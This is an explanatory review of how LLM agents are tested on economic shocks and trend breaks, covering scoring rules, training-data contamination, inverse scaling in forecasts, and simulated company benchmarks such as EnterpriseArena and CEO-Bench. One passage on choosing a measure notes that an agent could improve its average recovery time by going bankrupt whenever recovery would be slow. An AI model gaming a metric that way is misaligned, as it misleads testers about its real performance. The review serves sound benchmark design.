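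This experiment changes the description of frozen traffic, not the traffic itself, so it measures sensitivity to bad information rather than the response to a shock. The method would still suit a company simulation, where the adversary could choose the month, size and length of a slump, see how low the company's cash falls, and adjust the next slump accordingly.

Such a search will always succeed if there is no limit on how severe the adversary can make the slump. The "differential" version in the 2018 work addresses this by looking for conditions that make one system fail but not another. If the second system is a simple baseline policy, a company could have survived any slump the search finds. The search still doesn't show how common these slumps are, so an agent with 50 known failures may be safer than one with five.

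### Choosing a measure

A tester can score completed runs in four ways. *Survival rate* is the share of runs that reach the end without ruin. In EnterpriseArena, the simulated lender in *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, that means lasting all 132 months. *Maximum drawdown* is the largest fall from a peak during a run, as a percentage of that peak. *Expected shortfall*, a term from finance, is the average loss in the worst 5% of runs. *Time to recovery* is how long the agent takes to get back to its earlier peak. Forecasts need a separate measure, such as the Brier score or CRPS.

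These measures can disagree. Suppose that three agents each run a company worth $100,000 through the same shock 100 times.

- Agent C goes bankrupt in four runs. In the rest, it falls 30%, recovers in three months and ends with $150,000.
- Agent D never goes bankrupt. It falls 40% in 95 runs, recovers in a year and ends with $120,000. In the other five runs it never recovers and ends with $40,000.
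- Agent E goes bankrupt once. It falls 10% in the other 99 runs. In 95 of them it recovers after 20 months and ends with $105,000, and in four it never recovers and ends with $90,000.

| Measure | Agent C | Agent D | Agent E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean final value | $144,000 | $116,000 | $103,350 |
| Survival rate | 96% | 100% | 99% |
| Median maximum drawdown | 30% | 40% | 10% |
| Expected loss in the worst 5% of runs | $70,000 | $60,000 | $28,000 |
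| Median time to recovery | 3 months | 12 months | 20 months |

C has the highest mean and recovers fastest, D is the most likely to survive, and E has the smallest drawdown and the smallest losses in its worst runs. As with agents A and B, the choice between C and D depends on whether the investor owns one company or hundreds. E would suit someone who has to withdraw money at an unpredictable time.

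If testers leave bankrupt runs out of the average time to recovery, an agent can improve its average by going bankrupt whenever recovery would have been slow. Testers can fix this by counting those runs as never recovering. The worst 5% is ambiguous when shocks are rare. If 1% of real runs contain a shock, at least four-fifths of the worst 5% are calm runs. Testers should state whether they calculated the figure from shock runs only, as in the table, or from all runs after weighting.

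Real results show similar conflicts. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) compared methods for controlling agents that act in a physical or simulated space. Two of them, Reflexion and CoPAL, succeeded about equally often (56.3% and 55.8% of the time), but Reflexion's recovery cost was 4.8 times as high. *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) tested a stock-picking system on the first seven months of 2025. Of the six strategies compared, it had both the highest return and the largest maximum drawdown, each 32%. A fund that tracks the S&P 500 returned 8.5%, with a maximum drawdown of 19%. The system's designers did not let it hold cash, so the drawdown partly reflects their choice and not the models' judgment.

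### When the model already knows about the crash

Testers often use real market history because it contains crashes. But a language model's training data may describe those crashes, so the model can do well by using memorized outcomes, a problem called *contamination*.

In July 2020, Kodak announced a government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose about 318% the next day. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) gave Llama-3.3-70B only the company's name, its stock symbol and the date, and asked whether the price had gone up or down. The model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999.

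They then asked the same question about many companies and dates, and measured how much probability the model put on "up" or "down" instead of "unknown". This probability was well above zero for the years covered by the training data and dropped almost to zero right after the data ended in December 2023. The model's forecasts from news headlines were also more accurate where its recall was stronger. When recall was one standard deviation higher, the link between forecast and actual return was about a third stronger. The effect disappeared in 2024 data, as expected if memory was the cause.

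Hiding names and dates is an obvious remedy. Jeon and Lee replaced stock symbols with codes such as "STOCK_0026" and removed words like "iPhone" from the news. This stops a model from buying a stock just because it recognizes Apple. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) compares trading with real names and dates, with only the names or only the dates hidden, and with both hidden. When ten attackers tried to identify the hidden stock and date, they got both right at most 1.5% of the time.

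Hiding names does little to prevent recall if the numbers themselves are recognizable. *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs* (2026) found that hiding the name of a molecular property reduced a measure of exact recall only from 87% to 83%, compared with about 10% expected by chance. The models apparently identified the property from its unchanged values. Stock prices may have the same problem, since *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) cites evidence that models can recall past S&P 500 prices exactly.

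Famous crashes are probably the hardest events to disguise. A market that falls by a third in five weeks and then rebounds looks like early 2020 even if it is renamed. The average identification rate could therefore be low even when the rate is high for the few weeks that matter most in a test of shocks. Testers should measure the rate for the crash period separately, and could also rescale the prices or change the order of events.

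Jeon and Lee checked for leaks by shuffling their system's predictions among the stocks. The shuffled predictions were no longer accurate, which shows that the originals contained real information about individual stocks. But shuffling would also make remembered information useless, so the check can't distinguish memory from reasoning.

Contamination can also make an agent look worse. An agent that recognizes 2020 and expects a quick rebound may buy too early if the tester has removed the rebound from the simulation. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) cites research reporting that telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date works only partly.

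In invented worlds such as *CrashGym* and *TradeWar*, models have no historical outcome to remember. They can still draw on general knowledge of crashes, but using that knowledge is a legitimate skill. Testers can also use events that have not happened yet, as *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* does with economic statistics before their release. This rules out remembering the outcome, but testers can only study a crash this way if they wait for one to happen.

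## Forecasting a break in a trend

To decide how much cash to hold, an agent that runs a growing company has to judge how long the growth will last. If sales have doubled every quarter, they may double again or collapse. A single best guess can't represent both possibilities, so the agent needs a *distribution*, which gives a probability to each range of outcomes.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes a way to test such forecasts in freshly generated simulated worlds, so that a model cannot have memorized the outcome. In May 2026, the same three researchers used these worlds, along with artificial and real data, to compare 29 language models' forecasts of trends that grow fast and may suddenly end. At long range, the more capable models often gave worse forecasts. This pattern, called *inverse scaling*, had already been found by 2023 on tasks where larger models were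 more easily distracted or more likely to agree with the user. Many of those earlier cases reversed once models grew larger still, but in the May tests the most capable models were among the worst.

### Grading a whole forecast

The result depends heavily on how one scores a forecast. The *Brier score* grades the probability of a yes-or-no event, and lower is better:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

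The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A model that gives a crash a 70% chance scores 0.09 if the crash comes and 0.49 if it doesn't.

For a quantity such as next year's sales, a model can give percentiles instead. A 90th-percentile forecast of 200 means that the model sees a 90% chance of an outcome of 200 or less. *Pinball loss* grades one such percentile. If τ is the level (0.9 for the 90th percentile), q the forecast and y the outcome, then:

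Loss = τ × (y − q) if the outcome is above the forecast

Loss = (1 − τ) × (q − y) if the outcome is below it

Suppose the outcome is 100. A 90th-percentile forecast of 200 receives a penalty of 0.1 × 100 = 10, while a forecast of 2,000 receives 0.1 × 1,900 = 190. A forecast that is 100 too low would receive a penalty of 90, nine times that of one that is 100 too high, because a 90th percentile should lie above most outcomes. With these weights, a forecaster gets the lowest average penalty by reporting its actual estimate of the percentile.

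The *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS, grades the whole distribution. It equals twice the average pinball loss over all percentiles, and five percentiles give a rough approximation. Here are two forecasts that differ only at the top, for an outcome of 100:

| Percentile | Modest forecast | Loss | Steep forecast | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 60 | 4 | 60 | 4 |
| 25th | 80 | 5 | 80 | 5 |
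| 50th | 110 | 5 | 110 | 5 |
| 75th | 150 | 12.5 | 150 | 12.5 |
| 90th | 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 190 |
| Approximate CRPS | | 14.6 | | 86.6 |

The steep forecast could still have been reasonable, even though it looks about six times as bad at one percentile. If the outcome had been 1,500, the 90th-percentile forecast of 200 would have had a loss of 1,170, compared with only 50 for the forecast of 2,000. If 100 and 1,500 are the only possible outcomes, the forecast of 2,000 has a lower average loss whenever the chance of 1,500 is above about 14%.

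### Civilizations that rise and fall

The simulated worlds come from Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in the style of *Civilization*. Computer players run the competing civilizations, and the language model only forecasts. It reads a report on the game at turn 60, including the history of each civilization's treasury and territory, and gives five percentiles for quantities 30 to 210 turns ahead. The game then continues to show the actual outcomes. In the June paper, Lee and colleagues also asked nine models about the state of the game at turn 60. The models made almost no mistakes, so misreading the report does not explain their bad forecasts.

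The researchers ranked the models by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and compared that ranking with their ranking by forecast accuracy, measured by CRPS. The correlation between the two rankings is +1 if the more capable model is always more accurate and −1 if the order is exactly reversed. Among 28 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, the correlation was +0.67 at 30 turns and −0.42 at 210 turns.

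The reversal comes from quantities that can fall. At 210 turns, the correlation was −0.46 for the treasury, −0.36 for territory, −0.12 for population and −0.10 for the number of cities. It was +0.22 for the number of technologies, which can only rise in this data, and +0.12 for the overall score. Only the treasury's correlation was statistically significant by itself.

The treasury is a poor example of a rare shock, though, because it fell by more than 40% from its peak in 91% of cases. Territory, population and cities declined in 35 to 48% of cases, which is not rare either. Without the treasury, the correlation at 210 turns weakens to −0.26, which could easily be chance, although it is still −0.42 at 180 turns. The Freeciv result is about forecasting declines that a good player would expect, and it doesn't isolate the response to a low-probability event.

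The researchers count 55 worlds, but there may also be fewer independent cases than that, because the June paper attributes the same number of questions to 11 worlds. This suggests five civilizations in each of 11 games, and a war in one game affects several of them at once. The models are also not independent of each other, since some are variants of the same release. To check whether this affected the result, the researchers picked one model at random from each of 16 product lines and repeated this 10,000 times. The correlation at 210 turns was negative every time.

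Whether people would do better is unknown. In a pilot, ten people tried 24 of the questions, and their average forecast scored about as well as one that gave every possible answer the same probability.

### Epidemics and straight lines

Many things happen at once in Freeciv, so the researchers built artificial epidemics in which they controlled the break. They used the SIR model, which divides a population of N people into S who are susceptible, I who are infected and the rest who have recovered. On each day:

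New infections = β × S × I ÷ N

Recoveries = γ × I

Here β sets how fast the disease spreads and γ how fast people recover. At first nearly everyone is susceptible, so S ÷ N is close to 1 and infections grow by a constant percentage. With β = 0.375 and γ = 0.15, they grow by 22.5% a day and double about every three and a half days. Another 90 days at that rate would multiply infections about 85 million times, which is impossible in any population, so growth must end as susceptible people run out. The researchers also added a sudden break, an intervention between day 70 and day 149 that cut β by 30 to 70%.

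Each model received 60 days of unlabeled numbers from the rising phase and forecast up to 210 days ahead. Across 50 such series, the more capable of the 26 models tended to be less accurate (correlation of −0.57 between capability and accuracy).

For comparison, some series grew in a straight line, crashed and then resumed the same trend. More capable models were not worse at forecasting these, but it is unclear whether they were better. The relationship is described as positive in the main text, and two appendices give correlations of +0.52 and +0.59, but another appendix reports no relationship at any horizon. When the drop was permanent, the correlation was +0.70. A crash alone therefore doesn't cause inverse scaling, but the conflicting descriptions make it less certain than the +0.70 suggests that capability helps with a crash on an ordinary trend.

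The design also omits fast growth that continues through the whole forecast period. The researchers left it out because they would expect no inverse scaling there if the effect needs both fast growth and a break. But they would need to run that test to find out whether it needs both. One of their appendices concludes that the driver is the fast growth, "not the crash itself". If more capable models also did worse when fast growth continued, the problem would be forecasting steep curves in general, and the break would have little to do with it.

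### Model size and post-training

Models from different companies differ in many ways besides capability, so the researchers also compared four versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, two with 70 billion parameters and two with 405 billion. At each size, one was a base model, trained only to continue text, and the other had also gone through later training stages, called post-training.

All four continued the same 100 epidemics ten times each, along with 100 straight-line series that had no crash. The table gives their CRPS at 210 days. The trimmed mean leaves out the most extreme results.

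| Version | Epidemics, median | Epidemics, trimmed mean | Straight lines, trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, base | 190 | 3,100 | 6.0 |
| 70B, post-trained | 230 | 1.1 million | 7.3 |
| 405B, base | 680 | 67,000 | 5.8 |
| 405B, post-trained | 23,000 | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 5.8 |

The largest post-trained version forecast more infections than there were people, since no epidemic had a population above one million. Larger size and post-training each made the forecasts worse, and together they made them far worse than either did alone. Post-training multiplied the error by at least ten on 41% of the epidemics for the smaller model and on 63% for the larger one. At 16 days, neither size nor post-training had much effect.

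All four versions received only a string of numbers, because base models do not reliably follow instructions. Post-trained models normally get requests in chat form, so the format may have contributed to the failure, although it did little harm on the straight lines. The experiment also cannot show which part of post-training caused the failure, because Meta did not release intermediate versions.

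### Disease, house prices and hyperinflation

The real data covered Covid-19 in 60 country series, house prices in 19 metropolitan areas, 12 episodes of hyperinflation and 1,339 measles seasons in American states. The researchers report inverse scaling at long range in all four datasets. The correlation was −0.49 for Covid and about −0.4 for measles at 16 and 20 weeks. They treat the housing and hyperinflation results as showing only the direction of the effect, because there are so few cases.

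The researchers chose the Covid, housing and hyperinflation data because a break had already happened. Testing how models forecast a break requires such data, but it biases the comparison against models that extrapolate growth. Such a model will do badly on housing bubbles that burst, but might do very well on cities where prices kept rising. The researchers accept that they cannot use these datasets to estimate how often models would fail in ordinary use.

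Measles is a better test because the researchers included every usable season from 1928 to 1962, before the vaccine. Some selection remains, because a season needed a peak of more than 50 cases. The method also used the complete season to place each forecast before the peak, whereas a real forecaster does not know that the peak is still to come. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this use of the complete season in *ForecastBench-Sim*, a larger follow-up from November with nearly the same title as the June paper. The measles result also depends on a few models. Without three versions of Mistral Large, which forecast measles well despite their modest capability scores, the correlation at 16 weeks weakens from −0.40 to −0.20 and is no longer statistically significant.

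For influenza, there was no clear relationship between capability and accuracy. The theory doesn't easily explain this, since flu cases also rise quickly and then fall. Fast growth followed by a decline is therefore not always enough to produce the effect, which perhaps requires steeper or longer growth than a typical flu season has.

Telling the models what the numbers represented removed the inverse scaling for Covid and weakened it for housing, measles and the artificial epidemics. For hyperinflation, this information made no reliable difference, and an explicit hint that conditions might change made the forecasts worse.

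The Covid improvement may be due to contamination, since training data contain a lot about how the pandemic went. The hyperinflation results show that such knowledge doesn't always help. The researchers asked four models what was happening to the economy in each of the 12 episodes, and the models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers. Both misses concerned Indonesia from 1993 to 1997, where the models correctly described the boom that preceded the currency's collapse. Some models mentioned a possible break while forecasting and then dropped the idea. The agents in Okcu and colleagues' grid worlds also often failed to use information they had.

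### Why the Brier score gives the opposite verdict

On Freeciv's yes-or-no questions, more capable models did better, with a correlation of +0.45. These questions were different from the ones about percentiles, so the researchers also calculated a Brier score from the percentile forecasts. For each quantity that can fall, they set a threshold at the median outcome across the worlds and used each model's percentiles to calculate the probability of exceeding it. On the same forecasts, more capable models did better by the Brier score, with a correlation of +0.50, but worse by CRPS, with a correlation of −0.51.

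A model can have a better Brier score than another but a worse pinball loss. For example, suppose one series ends at 100 and another at 1,000, and the threshold is 500. Model W gives both series a 30% chance of ending above 500. Model C gives the first a 20% chance and the second an 80% chance. C's average Brier score is 0.04 and W's is 0.29, so C distinguishes the two series much better. But if C's 90th percentile for the first series is 20,000 and W's is 1,000, C's pinball loss there is 1,990 and W's is 90. The Brier score doesn't reflect this difference because 501 and 20,000 both count as "above 500".

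CRPS is the sum of the Brier scores at every possible threshold. On measles, the researchers tried nine thresholds, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of actual case counts. More capable models had better Brier scores at all nine but a worse CRPS. Most of the difference in CRPS must therefore come from thresholds above the 90th percentile, where these models put some probability on case counts that almost never occurred.

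Which score to use depends on the decision. A factory owner who wants to know whether demand will exceed current capacity needs the probability, and should prefer model C. A hospital that orders beds to match a 90th percentile would plan badly if it used C's figure of 20,000. Testers who ask only for probabilities won't see this problem. ForecastBench, the real-world benchmark from the same research institute, asks models to assign probabilities to events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, according to Epoch AI.

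### Better percentiles and larger overshoots

The more capable models gave wider ranges, so they were not overconfident in the usual sense of giving ranges that are too narrow, though these results might suggest that they were too sure growth would continue. Their 90th percentiles were also more accurate. An accurate 90th percentile lies above the outcome 90% of the time. For the Freeciv quantities that can fall, the models' 90th percentiles did so only 61% of the time at 210 turns, and for measles only 21% of the time at 16 weeks. The more capable models came closer to 90% on both.

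These models scored worse on CRPS because their overshoots, when they occurred, were so large. According to the researchers, outcomes usually stay near the median and rarely reach the upper tail, so a higher 90th percentile improves the score in a few cases, but the harm in the many others is greater. This explanation fits Freeciv reasonably well but not measles, where the outcome exceeded the 90th percentile in about four seasons out of five. A higher forecast would have improved the score in most of those seasons, so the worse overall score must come from a minority with enormous overshoots.

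The measles averages show the same pattern. The Mistral models had an average CRPS of about 390 to 420 cases, while o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and a reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast each averaged more than 100,000. A single absurd forecast can raise the average that much. If a model forecasts 1,300 seasons perfectly but sets its 90th percentile 1.3 billion cases too high in one other season, its average loss at that percentile is about 100,000. DeepSeek-V3 has a fairly low capability score, so such high averages are not limited to the most capable models.

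Comparing each model's median error, or scoring the logarithms of the numbers, would show whether capable models are also worse in a typical season. The Llama results suggest they can be, because the median error also rose with size and post-training. The distinction matters to anyone who relies on the forecasts, because a simple check can catch a forecast that exceeds the state's population but not one that is three times too high.

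Naming the subject in the prompt may reduce one error while worsening the other. In November, Lee and colleagues measured how often measles outcomes exceeded the models' 75th percentile at 20 weeks. This should happen at most 25% of the time, but in a matched set of forecasts it happened 85.5% of the time without labels and 91.8% of the time when the prompt named the disease. Naming the disease apparently led the models to forecast lower numbers. That would limit the extreme overshoots, and so weaken the inverse scaling, even though the upper end of the typical forecast became less accurate.

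### Would more reasoning help?

In the tests on artificial and real series, the researchers set reasoning to the lowest available level and left it off for Anthropic's models. This might have handicapped the models that gain most from reasoning.

They checked by rerunning three of the most capable models with extended reasoning on 300 measles series. Errors at 16 weeks changed by less than 5%, and the correlation with capability barely changed. In Freeciv, where the models ran at their default settings, the inverse scaling was if anything stronger (−0.56) among the models that reasoned before answering, but there were only 11 of them, so this evidence is weak. Limited reasoning probably isn't the main cause, but this is uncertain because the setting affected 13 models and only three were rerun.

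*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason why extra reasoning changes so little. The study forced models fine-tuned for forecasting to answer before they had reasoned, and the early answers and confidence largely matched the final ones. If general-purpose models behave the same way, a model that mentions a possible crash halfway through its reasoning may already have a forecast that leaves the crash out.

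### The follow-up from November

The November benchmark tested 24 models, including newer ones such as Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol. Lee and colleagues continued each of eight Freeciv games 1,000 times with different random events, so they could compare a forecast with a distribution of outcomes instead of a single outcome. Accuracy on quantities rose with capability, and the correlation was +0.59 overall and positive at every horizon. This looks like the opposite of the May result.

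But the questions were different. None concerned the treasury, which had shown the strongest inverse scaling. At least 240 of the 300 concerned totals that cannot fall, such as technologies known, wonders completed or cities captured since turn 60. In May, too, more capable models had better forecast the number of technologies. The new questions' shorter horizon of at most 150 turns can't fully explain the different results, because the correlation in May was already −0.36 at that distance. The scoring also differed, since the November team divided each error by the typical spread for that kind of question. The November paper does not cite the May work or try to explain the different results. Running the 24 newer models on the original treasury and territory questions would resolve much of the discrepancy.

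All of the models did much worse than a simple rule that adds the changes seen in other games to the current value. The rule's normalized error was 0.070, while the best model's was 0.402. The rule had an unfair advantage, because it used what happened later in other games, while the models saw only a report on turn 60. Still, the gap is so large that the models' shared lack of knowledge about how these games usually develop seems to matter more than the differences between them.

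More capable models also gave better forecasts of the epidemics in the follow-up, with a correlation of +0.75. For these four simulated outbreaks of 5,000 people each, the models received a report with the transmission rate, the number of contacts and the length of the infection. The May epidemics had been presented as numbers without context. A capable model may well work out where growth must stop when it has those facts, and extrapolate when it doesn't. A known population of 5,000 also limits any sensible forecast, which rules out the huge overshoots that hurt scores so much in May. Even so, only seven of the 24 models beat a forecast calculated from the standard SIR equations and the numbers in the report.

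### Asking directly about rare events

To size a buffer, an agent needs to know the probability of a rare event. None of the tests on trends required a model to estimate this, but the November team asked models to do so using Micropolis, an open-source version of the city simulator *SimCity*. They paused 15 cities at two points each and replayed the next ten game years 1,000 times from every pause, with random disasters switched on. This gave 940 questions about events with a true probability of 5% or less.

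The events had an average probability of 1.5%, and every model overestimated it. The models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%, with the more capable models overestimating less. No model did as well as a rule that always forecasts 5%, although choosing 5% relies on knowing that the events are rare.

An agent that forecast this way would be more likely to hold too much cash than to treat a 2% chance of a crash as zero. But the team named each event in a question, which prompts a model to take it seriously, whereas an agent running a company has to think of the crash on its own. The question format also mattered. Eight of the models overestimated rare events by about 15 percentage points on average when they got one question at a time, compared with 7 when they got 50 at once. In the one-question format, GPT-5 Mini answered exactly 0.65, one of the sample answers in the instructions,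 about a quarter of the time.

Another test in Freeciv measured how models revise a forecast after news, which was often bad. In 400 cases, the team told a model one fact about the 30 turns after the report, for example that a civilization had lost three cities, and asked for a new probability. When the fact clearly mattered, the models changed their forecasts in the right direction 86 to 94% of the time. However, they often changed them by the wrong amount, and on average the revised forecasts were no more accurate than the originals. The revisions were worst when the news was about the same quantity as the question, such as lost cities when the question was about the number of cities.

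### From a forecast to a decision

The models in these experiments never had to act on their forecasts. The May tests found inverse scaling in the upper percentiles, which matter to a company deciding how large a factory to build. A company deciding how much cash to hold cares more about the lower percentiles, and in Freeciv at 210 turns, the accuracy of the 10th percentile hardly varied with model capability.

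The model's treasury forecasts were very inaccurate. Lee and colleagues report in the June paper that, at 180 to 210 turns ahead, about half of the actual treasuries were below the model's 10th-percentile forecast. An agent that kept just enough in reserve to survive its own 10th-percentile outcome would forecast a 10% chance of running out of money, when the real chance was about 50%.

An agent might survive despite a poor forecast if it holds more cash than it thinks it needs, or spend everything despite an excellent one. *CEO-Bench* can compare agents' forecasts with their spending directly because it collects cash forecasts from the same agents that spend the money.

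## Holding reserves before a downturn: simulated companies

An accurate forecast of a downturn helps a company only if it can raise money in time. Lenders and investors are most cautious when many companies need cash, and deals take months to complete, so an agent has to build cash reserves before they seem necessary. In March 2026, *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* introduced EnterpriseArena, a simulated lender whose rules create this problem.

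### Money that arrives late

The agent is the chief financial officer of a consumer lending company with $15 million in cash, no debt and 5,000 borrowers. A run lasts 132 months and ends early if cash falls below zero. Each month the agent either requests funding, closes the books or does nothing. Closing the books produces accurate accounts, and without them, the agent has to rely on old reports and fragmentary records. Before acting, the agent can make up to 20 tool calls to check its cash, read records, study the market or project its cash flow.

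A funding request can fail:

Chance of success = market factor × company factor

The market factor depends on stock-market volatility when the agent sells shares and on interest rates when it borrows. For shares, the company factor falls by a quarter with each earlier successful sale, so it is about 0.42 after three. For loans, the company factor starts to fall once debt exceeds half of equity and reaches zero when debt is about 1.17 times equity. If a request succeeds, the agent receives 70 to 100% of the amount requested one to six months later.

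Suppose an agent requests funding every month until one request succeeds. With invented success rates, the chance that the money arrives before the cash runs out is:

| Cash left at the first request | Each request succeeds 50% of the time | Each request succeeds 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 51% | 27% |
| 12 months | over 99% | 87% |

An agent that asks for funding early is fairly safe even in a bad market. If it waits until it has four months of cash left, it may well fail even when the market is good.

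The wider economy follows the same path in every run, taken from real monthly data for January 2015 to December 2025, while the company's profit margins, customer growth and collections vary at random. The designers removed the dates and company names to limit contamination. Agents can look up past indicators but not future ones.

### Who survived

Eleven models played, along with two finance professionals. The table gives averages for the professionals and six of the models:

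| Player | Runs survived | Months survived | Money raised | Peak cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two professionals | 100% | 131 | $207 million | $181 million |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 117 | $92 million | $100 million |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 96 | $62 million | $54 million |
| GLM-5 | 20% | 69 | $73 million | $78 million |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20% | 69 | $26 million | $52 million |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 43 | $2 million | $39 million |
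| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 38 | none | $39 million |

The researchers report that 16% of the models' runs survived overall. That matches eight survivals in 50 runs, five by each of ten models, so it probably excludes Gemini. Gemini's 50% survival rate can't come from five runs, and the spread of its scores is consistent with two runs. Including those two would raise the overall rate to 17%.

The best model, Qwen3.5-9B, was also one of the smallest, with about 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It survived four runs out of five, while its relative with 397 billion parameters survived one. The researchers conclude that size does not predict success, but two equally good models would show a gap at least this large about one time in five. A revised version of *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* covers 23 models and four agent frameworks, and 15.4% of its runs survived, so the low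 survival rate doesn't depend on one framework or a few unlucky models.

According to the researchers, most failures came around months 40 to 60, when outside conditions turned from favorable to adverse. They report that the professionals had built up over $150 million in cash, mostly in the first 20 months, while most models stayed near their initial $15 million. The claim about the models is inconsistent with the researchers' own figures, in which every model's average peak was at least $38.8 million.

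Llama 3.3 70B never raised any money, but its company's cash still rose to about $39 million before running out. The simulation therefore lets even a passive agent prosper at first. An agent that checked its bank balance after two years would have seen more than twice what it began with.

### A slow decline

One GPT-5.4 run shows how much warning an agent could get. In month 0, the model read the accounts and concluded that "survival depends on moderating growth or raising capital soon". It then ran a cash-flow projection with the default settings, which showed cash doubling to $30.6 million within a year, and decided it didn't need to raise capital. The projection assumed that the company lent at 6%, although GPT-5.4 had just looked up market rates of 0.55% and 1.5%. Some of the models in Lee and colleagues' forecasting tests similarly identified a risk correctly and then dismissed it.

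The company's cash peaked at $40.3 million in month 24, then fell to $34.4 million in month 27 and $1.9 million in month 34. Funding takes at most six months to arrive, so a successful request in month 27 would have brought in money by month 33. Cash recovered to about $15 million by month 52, but GPT-5.4 still did not build a reserve, and the company went bankrupt in month 59.

By then, the model had stopped checking its balance. In month 58 it described its cash as a healthy $6.3 million, but that was the previous month's figure, and it actually had $0.55 million. Each tool call takes $5,000 off the final score, so checking the balance every month for 132 months would have cost $660,000, less than 1% of Qwen3.5-9B's average score.

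Qwen3.5-397B failed differently in the other run the researchers describe. It ran projections constantly, including four in month 31 alone, but never closed the books or read the company's internal records. It spent much of its effort comparing loan growth rates of 0.89%, 2% and 3%. None of its three possible actions sets the growth rate, so it was apparently changing an assumption in its projection. It finally requested emergency funding in month 33, with $261,000 left, and went bankrupt before any money arrived.

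Both companies declined over many months, so neither run tests the response to a sudden shock. If month 0 is January 2015, months 40 to 60 run from May 2018 to January 2020, and the pandemic, the closest thing to a sudden shock in the data, hit the American economy around month 62. Most of the agents had already gone bankrupt by then, so the pandemic can't explain most of the failures. The researchers also acknowledge that their simulation may not capture "black swan" events and leaves out extremes such as a total market freeze.

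The downturn may not have caused the bankruptcies. Llama 3.3 70B lasted 38 months on average, so its company often failed before the adverse period began. A passive company might run out of cash in a steady economy too. Repeating the runs with the economy held at its early, favorable level would test this. Without such runs, EnterpriseArena mainly shows that most models fail to raise money early or react when their cash declines.

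### How far to trust the human baseline

The two professionals who played appear to be the same people as the two experts who checked the simulator's accounts, including "the full trajectory" that it generates. Both pairs have more than 8 and more than 14 years of experience in corporate finance. If they checked the accounts before they played, they may have known roughly when cash would become scarce. Raising a lot of money in the first 20 months is sensible for anyone who runs a lender, but they may also have done it because they knew a shortage was coming.

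The researchers describe the two professionals as well informed because they closed the books in 94% of months. But the professionals averaged only 0.2 tool calls a month, or about 26 in a whole run, and players read the accounts through these tools. Unless the interface for human players displayed the results automatically, the professionals looked at few of the accounts they produced. They may have had so much money that there was little to monitor.

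The averages also combine two quite different strategies. The published means and spreads imply that one professional borrowed nothing and raised about $110 million by selling shares, while the other raised about $304 million, half of it in loans. Both sums exceed the total value of the company's shares at the start, which was $105 million. Real investors would probably hesitate to put in that much, but under the published formulas a request for $100 million is as likely to succeed as one for $1 million.

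The scoring makes such requests even more attractive:

Score = 5 × last year's revenue + final cash − $5,000 × number of tool calls

EnterpriseArena's score counts money from investors in full as final cash and deducts nothing for the share of the company the original owners gave up. About 90% of the professionals' average score was cash. In most businesses, a cash buffer is costly because the company could have invested the money or avoided selling part of itself. In EnterpriseArena, building a buffer by selling shares takes only a few monthly actions and raises the score.

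GPT-5.4 turned down fundraising partly to avoid "unnecessary dilution or debt". Avoiding dilution, the shrinking of existing owners' share when a company sells new stock, is normally reasonable, but it brought no benefit in this simulation. That makes the models' failure to build a reserve more surprising, but also less informative about real companies.

Qwen3.5-9B's success is also weaker evidence of foresight than it seems. It made its first funding request by month 3, with the explanation that the loan portfolio was shrinking and "we need to grow the portfolio aggressively". The money later served as a buffer, but the request was meant to fund expansion. The same habit might have ruined the company in a simulation where funding was expensive.

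### When a buffer competes with growth

*CEO-Bench*, the start-up simulation by Chen and colleagues, leaves out fundraising. The agent has $1 million and whatever it earns, so keeping a reserve means spending less on its product or advertising. This is closer to the choice the cautious students made in the Cambridge car game.

Conditions change in three ways over the 500 days. Customers' tastes drift, so a price that worked in the spring may not work in the autumn. A business cycle moves demand up and down in a smooth wave with some random noise, and the agent sees only delayed averages. Competitors improve their products in sudden jumps, after which customers expect more from every company.

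These jumps are the nearest thing in *CEO-Bench* to a shock. Their dates are random, and they tend to get larger as the run goes on. The size of each one is:

Jump = the larger of R and u × H

R is a random amount, H is the agent's stock of general product improvements that competitors have not yet matched, and u is a random share, normally between 0.2 and 0.5. When R is 1 and u is 0.4, an agent with 10 points of unmatched improvements has 4 of them copied by competitors, and customers' expectations rise by 4 points. If the agent has improved nothing, expectations rise by 1 point.

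Each jump lasts, so it resembles a small regime change. Only the random part fits the definition of a shock, because the agent's own research causes the rest. The jumps also recur, so an agent that reads the news on the simulated social network can learn to expect them.

Chen and colleagues tested 16 models, with three runs each. The table shows a selection:

| Model | Bankruptcies | Cash at the end of the best run |
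|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 of 3 | $12.63 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 of 3 | $11.31 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 | $2.40 million |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 of 3 | $365,000 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 of 3 | $75,000 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 of 3 | $44,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 3 | $33,000 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 of 3 | none |

Of the 48 runs, 25 ended in bankruptcy. All three models that finished a run above $1 million also went bankrupt at least once, while the three that always survived lost most of their money. This looks like the trade-off between agents A and B in the earlier example, except that B made a profit. Leaving the $1 million in a bank account would have done better than the best run of 13 of the 16 models.

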